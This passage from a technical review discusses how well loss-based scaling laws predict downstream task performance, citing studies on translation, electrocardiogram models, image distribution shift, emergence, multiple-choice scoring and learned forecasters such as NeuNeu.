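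The fitted curve has no flat stretch, which seems to contradict Du and colleagues. Mamba never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as on other tasks. But that loss can fall while the wrong options also become more likely, so accuracy can stay flat even as the loss falls smoothly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained their own models on far less text than the 500 billion tokens after which some of Du and colleagues' models were still guessing at exam questions.

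### When the target loss improves and the translations do not

Even the loss on the target task can be misleading. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in one or two languages, then finetuned checkpoints of it to translate. They never repeated an example during pretraining, so each checkpoint corresponds to a particular amount of source data. To measure how well the pretraining data suit a translation task, they defined an alignment score,

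alignment = P1 × P2 + 0.7 × P1 + 0.8 × P2,

where P1 is the share of the pretraining text in the language to translate from and P2 is the share in the language to translate into. For English to French, an even mixture of the two languages scores 1, French alone 0.8, English alone 0.7 and German alone 0.

More pretraining on the even mixture steadily improved both the loss on reference translations and the quality of the model's own translations, measured by BLEU. With pretraining on English text alone, the loss kept falling along a power law, but BLEU stopped following its trend beyond a certain amount of pretraining data and sometimes fell. This happened when the finetuning set was small (42 or 210 million tokens). When the model was finetuned on 21 billion tokens of translations, pretraining made almost no difference.

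ROUGE and COMET, two other measures of translation quality, behaved the same way, so the problem was not specific to BLEU. The mismatch may arise because the loss measures how well the model predicts each word given the correct preceding words, while the quality scores measure text that the model generated from its own preceding words, including any mistakes.

Poor alignment broke the link for English-to-French translation when models were pretrained on German or Romanian text, but not for English-to-German translation when they were pretrained on French or Romanian text. Isik and colleagues suggest fitting a formula to the translation scores of early checkpoints and treating a bad fit as a sign that the data are unsuitable. For the well-aligned mixtures, a formula fitted to the first four checkpoints predicted the later BLEU scores with an error of at most 0.061, measured by the Huber loss,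 which limits the influence of outliers.

In this failure, unlike a plateau that ends, more source data helped at first and then stopped helping or did harm. The same happened in the regression cases where the source and target answers differ.

### Heart recordings as a case outside language

Electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) make a simpler test because researchers can control the whole training set. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained more than 120 models with 20,000 to 200 million parameters. Their training sets ranged from about a thousand recordings to more than a million.

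Some models learned to recognise six labelled heart conditions (supervised learning). Others learned without labels, for example by filling in hidden heartbeats (self-supervised learning). To test a model on another dataset, Li and colleagues kept its features fixed and trained only a new output layer. They then fitted

excess target loss = K × (excess source loss)^κ.

An exponent of 1 would mean that halving the excess source loss also halves the excess target loss. Almost all the exponents were below 1. The averages were 0.47 and 0.27 for the two kinds of self-supervised model, and about 0.13 for both kinds of supervised model.

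Transfer was weakest to tasks unlike those in training. On detecting structural heart disease, a supervised transformer had an exponent of 0.05 and a self-supervised one had 0.34. Halving the excess source loss would cut the excess target loss by 3% for the supervised model and 21% for the self-supervised one. To halve the supervised model's excess target loss, its excess source loss would have to fall about a million-fold.

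A curve with an exponent of 0.05 would look flat over any range that researchers could practically test, but it would not lead to a threshold. In the regression example, this exponent corresponds to r = −0.95, close to −1, where the target error past the threshold would stop falling. A target curve that looks flat in practice could therefore be either a plateau or a very shallow slope.

The exponents make the comparison between training methods look more certain than it is. The two methods have different source losses, so halving one is not equivalent to halving the other. The supervised models were also close to their estimated lowest source loss, so a small error in that estimate changes the exponent a lot.

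### Evidence that source and target improve together

In image recognition, a large body of results counts against hidden plateaus. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models on one collection of images and tested them on that collection and on a different one. When they plotted accuracy on the second collection against accuracy on the first, the models usually fell close to a straight line. They stretched the axes near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change.

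| Source | Target | Models | Share of variation the line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a later version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a later version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
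| Animals at some camera sites | Animals at other sites | 66 | 0.881 |

One of their experiments varied only the amount of training data, using random subsets of CIFAR-10 that contained from 1% to 80% of its training images. Smaller subsets lowered both accuracies, but the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. A plateau in target accuracy would have appeared as a horizontal stretch.

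These results show that a change of distribution doesn't usually produce a plateau when the target is much like the source. CIFAR-10.2 contains the same ten classes, and a feature that helps recognise a truck in one set helps in the other. In regression, a plateau occurs only if the target gives much more weight to directions that vary little in the source and the correct answer depends on those directions. A mathematics test for a model trained on web pages is closer to that case than a second set of photographs is.

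The exceptions partly support this reading. The linear relationship did not hold when the target images had random noise added to every pixel, which creates variation in directions where ordinary photographs hardly vary. Miller and colleagues show in a simple theoretical model that such changes in covariance weaken the correlation. The relationship also failed on tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate at finding tumours in slides from the training hospitals scored between 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from the new one.

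Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that target accuracy can fall as source accuracy rises when the training data are noisy and include many features unrelated to the correct answer. They prove a lower bound on the target error of linear classifiers under these conditions.

### How many tasks improve predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study of models trained on several text collections. They counted a task as predictable if its score, plotted against a simple transformation of the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training), fell close to a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable by this standard.

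The other 28 behaved in five ways:

- the score got worse as the loss fell
- the score changed direction along the way
- the score improved, but with a lot of scatter
- the score had no visible trend
- the score stayed low and then rose steeply, in what the paper calls a breakthrough

Only the last of these looks like the end of a plateau. The 28 failures therefore show that forecasting from loss is unreliable, but they are not all cases of emergence. Some could be due to small test sets or differences between training runs.

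The relationship between loss and task score also changed with the text used to measure the loss, even though the models and their scores stayed the same. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large collection, followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code.

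Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues (2025) show three whose curves differed between the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The first study used fewer answer options per question, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in the first study and none in the second, where the models covered a narrower range of losses. A flat curve can therefore result from testing models whose losses are too similar. MMLU improved in both studies, but the shape of its curve and the amount of scatter differed.

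### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting task performance to multiple-choice scoring, which compares the correct option with a few specific wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong.

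To forecast accuracy, researchers therefore have to predict the probabilities of specific wrong options as well as that of the correct one. Pretraining loss involves no comparison between them, which helps explain why it is easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) suggest that separate scaling laws for the wrong options might be possible.

This is a second reason, besides the all-or-nothing grading of each question, why a multiple-choice curve can be irregular. It doesn't explain a long flat stretch followed by a steady rise, as on MMLU. A curve like that would require a real change in the model, like the late separation of correct and wrong options that Wei and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

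### Measuring very rare successes

For tasks where guessing almost never works, a more sensitive test can reveal progress that ordinary scoring misses. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer the same question until it had been right r times, where r was 1 or 2. If this took K attempts, they estimated the success rate as r/K. With a limit of around 100,000 attempts per question, they could detect success rates near 1 in 100,000.

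They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted

success rate = exp(−c/N^α),

where N is the number of parameters. The mirage paper derived the same form for exact-match scores. Using only the smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted the largest model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, to within 0.05%. The series includes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the forecast reached less than twice the size of the largest model behind it. Close agreement on one score over so short a distance says little about forecasts for a model ten or a hundred times larger.

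The estimate is also biased when r is 1. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the average of 1/K over many questions is about 0.7%, because a few lucky early successes greatly raise the average. The bias is proportionally larger for rarer successes, so it would make small models look better than they are and flatten the fitted curve.

On some other tasks, the success rate grew faster than the formula predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. The curves were smooth, but the acceleration remained after they corrected for coarse measurement. They rule out the explanation that the tasks simply need several steps in a row, and suggest that a model may contain several competing circuits for the same task, with better ones taking over as the model grows.

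Hu and colleagues (2023) say that their method does not yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small gains of weak models.

### Finetuning small models to see a threshold early

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that finetuning a small model on a task can lift it above chance, even if it performs at chance when given only a few examples in its prompt. On GSM8K, finetuned models began to improve at a lower level of overall capability than prompted models, and more finetuning data lowered that level further.

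The paper fits a formula, called an emergence law, that relates the amount of finetuning data to the point where improvement begins. Extending the formula back to prompting with a few examples gives a forecast of how capable a model must be before it can do the task without finetuning. Extrapolating a flat score cannot locate this threshold.

The method assumes that the threshold keeps moving in the same way as the finetuning data shrink to almost nothing. This is plausible if finetuning mainly helps a model use what it has already learned, but less so if finetuning teaches the skill itself. In regression, a few hundred target examples can sometimes replace a million source examples. In those cases, success after finetuning reveals little about when source data alone would be enough.

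### Forecasters trained on past runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast task performance instead of looking for a formula. The network, NeuNeu, takes as input a model's scores on a task during the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text. It then predicts the scores for the rest of the run. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

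On 66 multiple-choice tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve of score against average loss, were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the model's true later loss. A version of the network given only past scores, without losses, achieved about 90% of the improvement.

Knowing the future average training loss exactly was less useful for predicting task performance than knowing how the task score had changed early in the run. Adding the average loss to the past scores did not improve the predictions. The losses on individual tokens did help a little, which suggests that averaging discards relevant information. This agrees with the theories in which a smooth average hides many separate steps.

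Hu and colleagues also tested NeuNeu on model families outside its training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The logistic laws' errors were about four times larger on these families than on new runs of familiar models, while NeuNeu's errors remained the lowest of any method. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. Its 80% prediction intervals were also fairly well calibrated, containing 77.6% of the later scores.

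The method can have a small average error and still miss the few scores that jump, because most scores change slowly. It also needs the first fifth of a training run, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Hu and colleagues (2026) did not test it on tasks where the model has to write out an answer.

### Small models need careful tuning

Irregular results from small models may also come from poor training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest fitted model. They varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

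Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries the same few settings at every size will therefore underestimate how well small models can do and overestimate how steeply models improve with size. Similarly, the plateau and threshold in the regression theory assume a step size tuned to each sample size.

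These are forecasts of pretraining loss. To connect loss to capability, Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data with the same loss perform alike. They can use this finding to compare two model designs, but not to predict the loss at which a given ability will appear. They also warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate loss over a long distance.

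### Sample size rarely changes alone

Most of these studies can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of everything else that changes with it. Hu et al. (2023) trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the model size also doubled the data. Mayilvahanan et al. and Isik et al. mostly used checkpoints from within a run, where the number of updates and the learning rate change along with the number of tokens. Comparisons between published models are worse, because the models can differ in data, size, tokenizer and training settings at once.

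Developers of leading models often don't disclose their training data, which is a serious gap because the data strongly affect the relation between losses. For Meta's LLaMA models, Du and colleagues had to read losses and scores off published plots. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's task performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. As Hu and colleagues (2023) point out, it did not reveal the method, and it said some abilities remained hard to predict.

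The experiments with image subsets and with heart recordings varied the number of training examples for a fixed model, but they are not about language. The closest equivalent for language is a set of six runs by Du and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 67, 100, 125, 250, 375 and 500 billion tokens. All six ended with exam and word-problem scores close to chance. A model of the same size passed the threshold in the longer run of 3 trillion tokens. For that model and corpus, n0 was therefore between 500 billion and 3 trillion tokens, although the longer run also used a different batch size and learning rate, and each length was run only once.
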